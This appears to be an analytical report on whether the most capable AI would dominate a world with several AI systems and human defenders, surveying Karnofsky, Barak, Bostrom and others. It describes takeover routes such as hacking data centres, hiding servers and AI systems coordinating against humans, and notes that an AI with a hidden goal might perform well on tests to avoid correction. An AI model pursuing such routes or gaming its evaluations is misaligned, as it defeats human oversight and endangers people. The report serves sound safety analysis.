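# Would the most capable AI dominate a world with several AI systems and human defenders?

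## The question and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems take control of the world away from humans and keep it. Several companies now own powerful AI systems, so people resisting a hostile one could turn to the others for help. Writers on the risk often leave this out and assume that humanity would face a machine far more intelligent than any person with nothing comparable to fight back with. Researchers disagree about how much difference help from other AI systems would make.

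Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, gives a full version of the usual picture. He uses "defeat" literally, to mean that the AI side could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if the whole world fought it. He repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of what a far-superhuman system might do, including designing better AI, hacking software across the world, manipulating people, getting rich quickly, and inventing weapons that can beat armies and be built quickly and cheaply. Karnofsky then argues that the AI side could win with only human-level skills. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

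Both versions leave the humans without AI help. Karnofsky openly asks the reader to suppose that humans keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow them. Without that supposition, the attacker has rivals, some perhaps nearly as capable, whose owners do not want to lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI before it succeeds. The humans under attack also have their own AI, which can look for intruders, repair software and work on countermeasures at the same speed as the attacker.

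### An example world

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's compute. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems, and a misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve. Two other AI systems, which do serve their developers, control 60% between them. The remaining 39% is in ordinary commercial use, such as customer service, logistics and film effects. The numbers are invented, but the division into attack, defence and neutral use comes from *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory.

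The resource ratio is one side's resources (compute, money, weapons, people) divided by the other side's. If we count only compute, the ratio in this world depends heavily on what happens to the commercial share.

| The commercial 39% | Defenders | Misaligned AI | Resource ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out of the conflict | 60% | 1% | 60 to 1 |
| joins the defenders | 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 |
| falls to the misaligned AI | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |

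An attacker that hacked into poorly guarded commercial data centres would therefore gain far more than one that doubled its own holdings by honest trade.

The shares don't determine which system is the most capable. If it is one of the developers' systems, the misaligned AI has less capability and fewer resources, so it has little chance of dominating. The question is harder if the misaligned AI gets more out of each unit of compute than any other system does, because it is then more capable but still has fewer resources.

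### Definitions

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define it in much the same way. These definitions compare the AI only with people, so a world could contain several superintelligences, and one could be much weaker than another.

Defenders are the humans and institutions that resist an attempt to seize power or cause mass harm, and the AI systems that work for them. In the example world, the two developers' systems count as defenders as long as they actually serve their developers.

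In a multipolar world, several actors hold comparable power and none can impose its will on all the others. In a unipolar world, one actor, human or AI, can do so. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control if it chooses. A holder might decline. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom expects less restraint from an AI than from a government because many of the things that hold people back, such as a reluctance to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, need not apply to a machine.

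Other terms connect resources to results. The offence-defence ratio is how many units of defensive effort it takes to cancel one unit of offensive effort. At a ratio of 10, the misaligned AI could tie down a tenth of the world's compute with its 1%. At any ratio above 60, the two developers' systems could not contain it without help. A contest success function is a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the resources each commits. In a very simple one, each side's chance equals its share of the resources committed, so the misaligned AI would beat the two developers' systems one time in 61. Strategy-stealing is the argument that a side can keep its share of influence by copying whatever works for its rivals. If the argument holds for the defenders in the example world, an attacker that starts with 1% of the influence should keep about 1%.

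### What "dominant" can mean

People use "dominant" for an actor that could beat everyone else combined, for one that only holds the largest share, and for one that could ruin the outcome for everyone. In this report, it means just an actor that would win a conflict against all the others combined.

Holding the largest share is a much weaker condition. Suppose one of the two developers' systems has 35% of the world's compute, the other has 25%, and thousands of firms own the commercial compute. The larger system then has more than any other single actor, but it would still face 65% if the rest combined against it. We can't tell from the shares alone whether the others would combine in time.

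An actor can be able to ruin things for everyone without being able to win. Under nuclear deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues model their own proposal on, each of two states can destroy the other but neither can win. An AI could be in a similar position. If the misaligned AI with 1% of compute released an engineered pathogen while it still depended on power stations and chip factories that people run, it might kill a large part of humanity and then stop working when the electricity failed. That would be a catastrophe even though the AI would not have won.

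Ruin can happen without any actor wanting it. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a long, indecisive war between AI systems in which no party is dominant and humanity ends up as a civilian casualty. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how advanced AI might shift power between nations, lists existential catastrophe as a stable outcome separate from the unipolar and multipolar ones.

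The distinction affects what an argument can establish. A proof that the misaligned AI could never defeat the other 99% would not show that people would survive its attempt. Evidence that an AI can help make a terrible weapon is evidence of danger, but we can infer little from it about who would rule afterwards.

### Capability and power

A system's capability is what it can do with given means, while its power is what it can bring about against resistance. Barak illustrates the difference with North Korea, whose nuclear arsenal he puts at more than 50 bombs, each at least as strong as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He writes that the country might well have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons. Today the same arsenal faces stronger opposition, and North Korea is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per capita.

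The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's term, noting that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. So no threshold of intelligence can by itself mark the point at which an AI could take over, because the threshold changes as the rest of the world does.

Capability and power can also change separately. Suppose the misaligned AI learns to find flaws in software that no human expert could find. This makes it more capable, but not more powerful if the developers' systems found and repaired the same flaws a week earlier. Conversely, an AI that captures the commercial 39% becomes far more powerful without becoming more capable. A developer can measure much of a system's capability by testing that system alone, but to estimate its power, the developer needs a description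 of everyone who would resist it, including how quickly they would notice.

### Where the question comes from

The dispute took much of its present shape in late 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would at some point improve so fast that its project pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, summarized the claim as a single AI growing within roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this would mean growth of more than 20 orders of magnitude.

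In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two years rather than a week. In a world with rivals, that difference matters a great deal. One objection in the comments was that if such an AI became visible after the first year, the world would have another year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. How much warning defenders get therefore depends on secrecy as well as speed.

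Hanson's counter-argument began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the results to itself until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He then asked why nothing like this had happened. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who had set out to build tools that would speed up the building of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with working hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users rather than from one group.

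He also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the others. Gaps widen when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They narrow when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they buy inputs from each other. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own. The most important was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, which he used to explain why human brains succeeded and why Engelbart's team failed to take over anything. The two men largely agreed on what would produce a runaway winner but disagreed about whether AI development would meet those conditions.

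Hanson's view has some historical support. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts three times when the world's overall capacity began to grow much faster (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and finds that the gains were "spread increasingly equally" from one to the next. He calls this a useful but weak guide, and three cases are very few. The first also fits Yudkowsky's view fairly well, since humans displaced their nearest relatives rather than sharing the gains with them.

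In an in-person debate in 2011, Yudkowsky defended and Hanson opposed the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would "quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Hanson records the motion in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. It concerns shares, so a first mover could satisfy it by ending up with a fifth of the world economy, which would be extraordinary but would still leave four fifths to its opponents. UberTool, too, "takes over the world" only in the sense of winning most markets. Much of the debate fails to distinguish a very large share from the power to beat everyone, and Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that power.

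Bostrom's book gave the two outcomes the names that most later writers use. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and could then form a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the highest level. This is the unipolar outcome. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, credit the same book with the multipolar outcome and define it as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Their definition is looser than the one above because it also covers a world in which one actor could take over but chooses not to.

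It is not obvious whether people would be better off if one AI dominated or if many survived. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good result. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to bargain as members of a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome, though persistent war between the AI systems could reverse that judgment. A multipolar world can also have no humans among its powers. Rodriguez, introducing an interview recorded in September 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, describes a world in which just a handful of superintelligent systems effectively control everything, including robot armies.

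### Three positions

Barak and others hold that defenders with AI can maintain a balance of power, because the harm a misaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to theirs. A second group, following Yudkowsky, holds that the most capable AI wins anyway, because its lead grows or it finds methods that a larger but less capable side cannot counter in time. Karnofsky, replying to the balance-of-power idea, argues that AI systems with goals unlike ours may coordinate against humans, whoever owns them. In the example world, this would put 61% of the compute on one side and at most 39% on the other.

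## The case that defenders with AI keep the balance

Barak, a Harvard faculty member, has published two versions of this position. In the 2022 version, the defenders have AI that does excellent work on limited tasks but makes no long-range plans of its own, and the argument rests on how little anyone can gain from very long plans. In the January 2025 version, the defenders have superintelligence, and the argument rests on who controls most of the computing power.

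### Humans with short-term AI

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman granted that one AI system may someday far outperform every human across many fields, but denied that it would therefore defeat humanity. People resisting a hostile AI can use every tool they have, including other AI, whereas a chess player is not allowed to consult an engine during a game.

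Barak and Edelman sort AI systems by whether their goals are short-term or long-term. A short-term goal has a product that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software, a bridge design or a mix of stocks to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as raising a country's GDP over a generation, takes planning on the scale needed to seize the world, over years and across many people. They count an agent as having a goal if, looking back, pursuit of that goal is the simplest explanation of the agent's behaviour.

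They argue that humans lose control only if two hypotheses are both true. The first is that some powerful AI will have long-term goals. The second, stronger hypothesis is that in several key domains only AI with long-term goals will be powerful, so anyone who didn't use it would be at a severe disadvantage. If the second is false, a hostile AI with long-term goals would face people whose short-term AI writes code, designs machines and finds software flaws about as well as its own components do. It would have to beat people who have the tools of that time rather than those of 2022.

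Barak and Edelman isolate the value of planning by comparing two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is staffed entirely by AI. If an AI adviser proposed selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human could check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive would add something only if it found strategies that nobody could explain in such terms, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The firm would have to follow such a strategy blindly to benefit. They see little or no evidence that these strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

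The human-led firm may not stay human-led for long. The EA Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical about superintelligence, foresees chief executives handing most or all big decisions to AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* asked how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into "AI with a human peripheral". Another commenter replied that outsiders would trust a human-led side more, which would be an advantage wherever winning depends on allies.

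Chess is a bad precedent for the human-led firm. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero appeared. They presume the humans had become unnecessary. Their case therefore depends on long-range strategy being unlike chess.

### Do returns to intelligence fall as plans get longer?

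Barak and Edelman base this view mainly on an argument about forecasting. Better weather models help a great deal over the next few days, but their advantage shrinks with time until a simple baseline does about as well. Barak and Edelman expect that in any large system with many unpredictable actors, more intelligence likewise stops improving forecasts past some horizon. AI should therefore have its greatest advantage on problems that are hard enough to reward skill but have a short enough horizon for skill to matter. An AI engineer might easily outclass an unaided human one, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any.

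For evidence about people, they use the scores of Swedish men on army entrance examinations, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compared across occupations.

| Occupation | Score above the mean (standard deviations) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
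| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. On a normal curve, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean is about the 80th percentile, and 1.2 is about the 88th. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above the mean.

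The table only weakly supports that conclusion. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, as we would expect if intelligence did help with larger jobs. A LessWrong commenter also noted that when a job needs several qualities, selecting people for the others lowers their average intelligence, even if more intelligence would always help. If boards gave equal weight to intelligence and eleven unrelated traits, an executive three standard deviations above the mean on the combined score would, on average, be only 0.87 standard deviations above it in intelligence. Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that firms paying so much would presumably hire cleverer executives if it were worthwhile. But candidates who excel at everything are rare, so a board might still have to give up some intelligence to get the other traits.

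The scores also span a narrow range. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that differences between people arise without much variation in brain size or architecture. It also suggests that AI on current hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if a transistor had to switch a thousand times to imitate one firing of a neuron. At that speed, a year of thought would take about 53 minutes. We can learn almost nothing about such a system from a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between Swedish doctors and executives. But thinking faster doesn't make next year's weather predictable, so the forecasting argument could hold without the Swedish data.

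Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the forecasting argument in the LessWrong comments. She argued that chaotic systems lose all trace of their starting conditions only when they are bounded. Wealth and technology, she said, have no upper bound on any scale that matters here, and they have long kept growing without settling down. Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. Complex rules are more sensitive to noise, so simple ones should predict better over long periods.

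His reply holds for the most elaborate schemes but doesn't answer Kosoy's main point. An AI doesn't need to predict the world in ten years to know that more compute, money and allies will be useful then. But humans can follow the same simple rule of gathering resources, so the advantage would go to whichever side did it better.

Another commenter observed that an AI with no advantage in long plans would make short ones, such as breaking into computer networks and using the captured machines to run itself. Barak and Edelman answer that people with short-term AI could greatly increase the amount of software mathematically proven to meet its specification, which would close many routes of attack. Barak added that short-term AI should be good at hacking because the task is well specified, since people can check whether an exploit works. Both sides would then have similar tools, and the number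 of tools on each side would matter more than which side had the cleverest strategist.

### Longer tasks since 2022

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could when Barak and Edelman wrote. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, drawing on METR's data file in October 2026, puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 61 hours. The 12-hour estimate is roughly 200 times GPT-4's. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above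 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

This growth counts against a supporting claim in the 2022 essay about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Barak and Edelman warned that the useful signal from such training may shrink exponentially as tasks take more steps. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers have evidently reduced the errors at each step, or found ways around the problem, faster than this warning suggested.

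METR's 12-hour time horizon counts less against the claim about strategy. Twelve hours is a day and a half of work, while a working year is about 2,000 hours. The horizon would reach a working year in about 22 months if it kept doubling every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024. Even then, a longer task would not necessarily have a longer-range goal. METR mainly tests software tasks whose results it can score, and these do not resemble a contest lasting several years against opponents who adapt. Barak and Edelman would call nearly all of these tasks short-term. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less.

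Low reliability is a further obstacle. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of only about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. An AI secretly preparing to seize power might not get a second chance after a failure, unlike a company that can discard bad software and try again.

A demonstration from May 2026 has the same limits as evidence. Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, agreed that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. Simple operating systems are common student projects, but the group found that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. It also found that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, so people had given the agents the goal in great detail.

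AI can now keep working for much longer than a reader of the 2022 essay might expect, but the idea that great intelligence gives little advantage in multi-year strategy is still mostly untested.

A more serious weakness of the essay is its assumption that people can rely on short-term AI not to develop plans of its own. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that training might produce long-term goals by accident, but expect this to be easier to avoid than misalignment in a system built to plan. A LessWrong commenter argued that an AI that acquired almost any long-term goal during training would have a reason to perform well, because good performance would keep its developers from changing the goal. Its test results would then look the same as those of a system with no goal beyond the task, and some of the defenders' own AI tools might be working against them.

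### Relative power among superintelligences

In a 2025 essay on Windows on Theory, Barak drops the assumption that defenders use only short-term AI. He expected AI to reach human-level technical ability within two to four years and to exceed it in a growing number of areas. He writes that the opinions are not his employer's and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who commented on the essay, may not share them.

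He claims that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His comparison with North Korea supports the point that no fixed level of strength guarantees victory, but it is less reassuring about safety. North Korea's far stronger rivals have not disarmed it and still live with the risk that it will use its nuclear weapons. They also had decades to watch it develop them, while defenders might have much less time to react to an AI.

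Barak measures intelligence in units of compute, which he calls an oversimplification. Superintelligence then becomes something people can own in different amounts, like money or weapons, and use for attack, defence or neutral work, as in the example world. Today's order survives, he argues, because societies spend more on defence, policing and other safety measures than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. AI amplifies the spending on both sides, so the order should survive as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'.

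We can write this as an inequality, although Barak doesn't. Let D be the compute that defenders spend on safety and A the compute that attackers spend on harm. Let d and a be the amounts of useful work that each side gets from one unit. The defenders keep the upper hand while

dD > aA, or equivalently D/A > a/d.

Here a/d is the offence-defence ratio. If AI helps both sides equally, a/d is 1 and the defenders only need more resources than the attackers. Barak concedes that AI might help attackers more, which would change the safe ratio of resources, but answers that the amplification factor is not infinite. That is surely right, but it only shows that some ratio would be safe, not that the defenders could reach it. In the example world, they could not make up for a factor of 100. The relationship between the ratio of resources and the chance of winning is also less simple than this inequality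 suggests.

D is the compute that people spend on defence, which may be much less than the compute that friendly developers own. If the developers in the example world use nine tenths of their compute to serve customers, their advantage is 6 to 1 rather than 60 to 1. They could move more compute to defence in an emergency, but only after noticing the attack. Barak therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and countermeasures at all times.

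He also argues that very large attacks are disproportionately difficult. Killing a thousand people in a single attack, he notes, is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller ones. He expects damage to follow an S-shaped curve as effort increases. Extra effort achieves little at first, then damage rises steeply, and finally it levels off because the last survivors are extremely hard to reach. A shift in the balance between attack and defence changes how much effort a given amount of damage takes, but the curve remains S-shaped.

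The flat top of the curve is a reason to doubt that an attacker could kill everyone. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an attacker could kill a large part of humanity, or destroy governments while leaving most people alive. An AI that wants control may not need to get near the top of the curve. Barak and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt have disagreed about how steep the curve would be for biological weapons.

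Barak also doubts that a lack of intelligence is what holds attackers back. He argues that the defenders at Pearl Harbor, on 11 September 2001 and on 7 October 2023 would have benefited from better reasoning and better information. The attackers, in his view, might not have attacked if they had predicted the results better, since such attacks usually failed to advance their aims. This is plausible for those cases, but a misaligned AI that predicts results well would wait until it expected to win, so better judgment would make its attacks rarer and more dangerous.

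The essay also rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that at some level of technology civilization will be devastated by default. Barak expects aligned superintelligences, if they dominate, to discover any dangerous technology first, such as a cheaper way to enrich uranium for bombs, and give people time to prepare. He adds that the COVID-19 pandemic showed that governments can mobilize quickly and impose harsh restrictions. But early discovery helps only if a defence can be built, and whether defenders can match an attacker's methods is a separate dispute.

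Detection could also help the defenders. An attacker needs only one useful answer from a model that is meant to refuse dangerous requests, but if the AI company also monitors what people ask, the attacker has to escape notice every time. This favours defenders only as long as they can see the attacker's activity, so it would do little against an AI running on hardware that no defender monitors.

### What the later version requires

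Barak concedes that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed. His argument therefore requires that several actors have superintelligence and that most of the compute in use serves people who want to keep the peace. The 2022 argument required less because it relied on short-term tools, which have no plans of their own and so could not join a rebellion the way superintelligent defenders might.

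The difference is large in the example world. Suppose again that the developers' systems have 35% and 25% of the compute, but that the larger one is also misaligned. If it joins the attacker, the hostile side has 36% of the compute and the defenders have 25%. The developers' mistake about one system has then turned the defenders' 60-to-1 advantage into a disadvantage, without any new weapon or invention.

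Barak considers alignment unsolved. He wants AI systems to follow human-written specifications reliably, even when an adversary supplies some of their input, and says nobody yet knows how to achieve this. He also argues that AI will not become safe without deliberate work, and that an AI scientist will not arrive in time to solve the problem for us. The 2025 essay describes a world in which humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, but it offers no evidence that current methods will produce that world.

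### Intelligence without power

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that the most intelligent system would rule. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they argue that humans became powerful by using tools, not through raw intelligence. Barak and Edelman similarly observe that people have increased the world's GDP about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, with the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

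Narayanan and Kapoor therefore separate capability from power, as Barak does. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and predict that control will stay mainly with people and organizations, with more and more human work consisting of directing and controlling AI. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes their diagram of the disagreement. On the superintelligence view, greater capability leads more or less automatically to greater power, so safety depends on the powerful system having good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation can stop capability from turning into power.

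The history of tools supports this case only up to a point. Early humans had to accumulate knowledge over thousands of generations. An AI learns much of that knowledge during training and can help design the next tools, so its intelligence may turn into power much faster than ours did. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on LessWrong, also disputes that AI is a tool people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs.

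Kapoor and Narayanan themselves limited the argument in May 2026. They expect AI to change the labour market slowly because companies have to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation, but they note that an attacker can cause harm without doing any of this. They propose resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands. They consider such restrictions brittle because rivals, especially states, can match the best systems within months. If that is right, it supports Barak's assumption that many actors will have comparable AI. But the defences still have to reach the organizations that need them, which adopt new technology as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

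## The case that the most capable AI wins anyway

By Barak's inequality, the misaligned AI in the example world can still win if it uses its compute efficiently enough. People who expect the most capable AI to win anyway make two distinct claims, one about quality and one about quantity. The first is that past some gap in intelligence, no number of weaker minds can make up the difference. The second is that whoever first trains a human-level AI can run enough copies of it to outnumber the opposition. Both claims favour the AI against unaided humans, but they can favour different sides when the defenders also have AI, because the side with the most compute can run the most copies, whether or not it has the best system.

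### Better minds

Bostrom's book distinguishes a mind of higher quality from a faster mind or a larger group of minds. In Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, such a system would make better plans than humans could imagine and would avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. Defenders could then expect few failed attempts to warn them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares people facing an AI that has rapidly improved itself to three-year-olds trying to contain an adult, which suggests that adding more human defenders would not help much.

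A small calculation shows how strong the quality claim has to be. Suppose a defence depends on finding one insight, and each of N minds working independently has a probability p of finding it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each weaker mind has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an insight, a million of them working independently will reach it about 63% of the time. Numbers can therefore make up for a very large difference in ability, provided that each weaker mind has some real chance. The quality claim holds only for insights where that chance is practically zero for everyone but the most capable system. However, copies of one AI tend to fail at the same problems, so a million copies may be worth far fewer than a million independent attempts, which somewhat strengthens the quality claim.

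A much faster mind can do the work of many people. It can also finish a long chain of reasoning sooner, which extra people can't do when each step depends on the last. But defenders whose AI runs on similar hardware would have about the same speed, so speed is mainly an advantage over humans.

The same goes for most of the comparisons used to illustrate the quality claim. Hendrycks and colleagues also liken a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but in the example world nobody has it alone. An AI could surpass us by as much as an adult surpasses a toddler and still be only slightly better than a rival that another company trained a few months earlier by much the same methods. To beat that rival through quality, the leading AI would have to be much better than other AI systems that exist at the same time. The usual explanation for how such a gap could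 arise is that a small lead grows.

### More copies

Karnofsky gets his estimate of several hundred million copies by dividing the compute needed to train a system by the compute needed to run it. He uses Ajeya Cotra's forecasting framework and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year.

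The number of copies depends on how much compute each one needs. If each needed ten times as much, there would be 30 million copies, still enough for a very large organization. Karnofsky also treats the first year's number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to use hardware more efficiently, which might raise their number into the billions.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a nearer date and a smaller number in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, which matches the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so every million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Amodei adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical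 world or the software they use to respond.

People could try to switch the servers off, but Karnofsky argues that the AI side would look for property that is safe from shutdown, where it could run servers and factories. It might get people to rent the space in their own names by paying or threatening them, make a deal with a government, or take over its developer's servers while pretending to do ordinary work. Even a fairly modest site could run a huge number of copies of the AI.

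But the defenders can run copies too. If all the compute in the example world could run a billion copies of a human-level system, the misaligned AI could run 10 million and the developers 600 million. Copying by itself doesn't improve the attacker's position, because each side can run copies in proportion to its compute. The quantity claim explains why AI could defeat humans who have no AI of their own, but when several actors have AI, the advantage in numbers goes to whoever owns the most hardware.

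The defenders would lose this advantage if AI systems coordinated against humans, as Karnofsky fears. Even if systems from different companies never cooperate, the developers' 600 million copies help only if they are comparable to the attacker's and loyal to the developers. If the defence depends on an insight that the developers' systems can't reach, most of those copies are useless.

Loyalty is a problem because copies of a model share their training. In a human army, a few soldiers may be traitors, but a general who rebels has to persuade the others to follow. If training has given one copy of a model a hostile goal, it has given every copy the same goal. The defenders could therefore lose more than half their copies at once if they are wrong to trust the larger developer's system.

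Karnofsky argues that keeping most compute away from AI would not be safe either. He borrows Carl Shulman's description of such a world as one with "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people, and rent more servers under the cover of a trading firm. It could take over the commercial 39% in the example world this way. An attacker starting from 1% would reach 40% after a little more than five doublings, so the outcome depends on how fast it can double and whether the defenders grow as fast.

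### How a lead in time becomes a lead in resources

Suppose that two projects follow the same path of growth, with one of them L months behind the other. If the resources of both double every D months, the follower now has what the leader had L months ago. The leader has since doubled its resources L/D times, so the ratio between them is

2^(L/D).

If the follower is three months behind and doubling takes four months, the leader's advantage over the follower is about 1.7 to 1. That ratio stays constant for as long as the growth lasts, although the absolute gap widens. At that growth rate, a 60-to-1 ratio corresponds to a lead of nearly two years.

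Growth might itself speed up, since AI can improve AI. One simple way to describe this is hyperbolic growth, in which the leader's resources are proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is a date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower reaches infinity L months later, so its resources are proportional to 1/(T + L − t). Dividing one by the other gives

1 + L/(T − t).

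Now the ratio grows as T approaches. The table shows what happens when the lag is one month.

| Time left before T | Leader's resources compared with the follower's | Time the leader needs to double again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 to 1 | 15 days |
| 3 days | 11 to 1 | 36 hours |
| 12 hours | about 60 to 1 | 6 hours |

A month's lead becomes overwhelming only in the last row, where the leader is doubling its resources in hours. No project could build chip factories and power stations at that pace. Software might improve much faster than new hardware could be built, but that improvement would also have to slow down at some point. The last row is therefore better read as a sign that the formula is unreliable at such speeds than as a forecast.

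The leader still has an advantage under a more modest assumption, that growth speeds up until resources double every week and then stays at that rate. Once both projects reach that rate, a four-week lead gives the leader 16 times (2^4) its rival's resources. When resources double every four months, the same lead gives it only about 1.2 times as much. A lead that hardly matters today could therefore matter a great deal later if it stays the same number of weeks.

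Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom in which an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which the AI itself drives most of its improvement. It becomes strongly superintelligent three months later. A project with a six-month lead would reach that level three months before the next project reached the crossover point. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

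METR's 89-day doubling time for task length implies that a system six months behind the leader can currently handle tasks roughly a quarter as long. This is a noticeable handicap, but it is in capability, not in the resources each side has. Real leads would be in this range if rivals catch up as quickly as Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

All these calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the follower repeats the leader's path at the same speed, which keeps the lead the same length. A follower that copies the leader's discoveries will catch up faster, and one that loses staff, customers or chips to the leader will fall further behind.

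### Can a leader keep its lead?

Many researchers expect a "soft takeoff", in which AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing and stealing each other's technology. They often conclude that no project could take over, since none would innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance that this conclusion is wrong above 30%.

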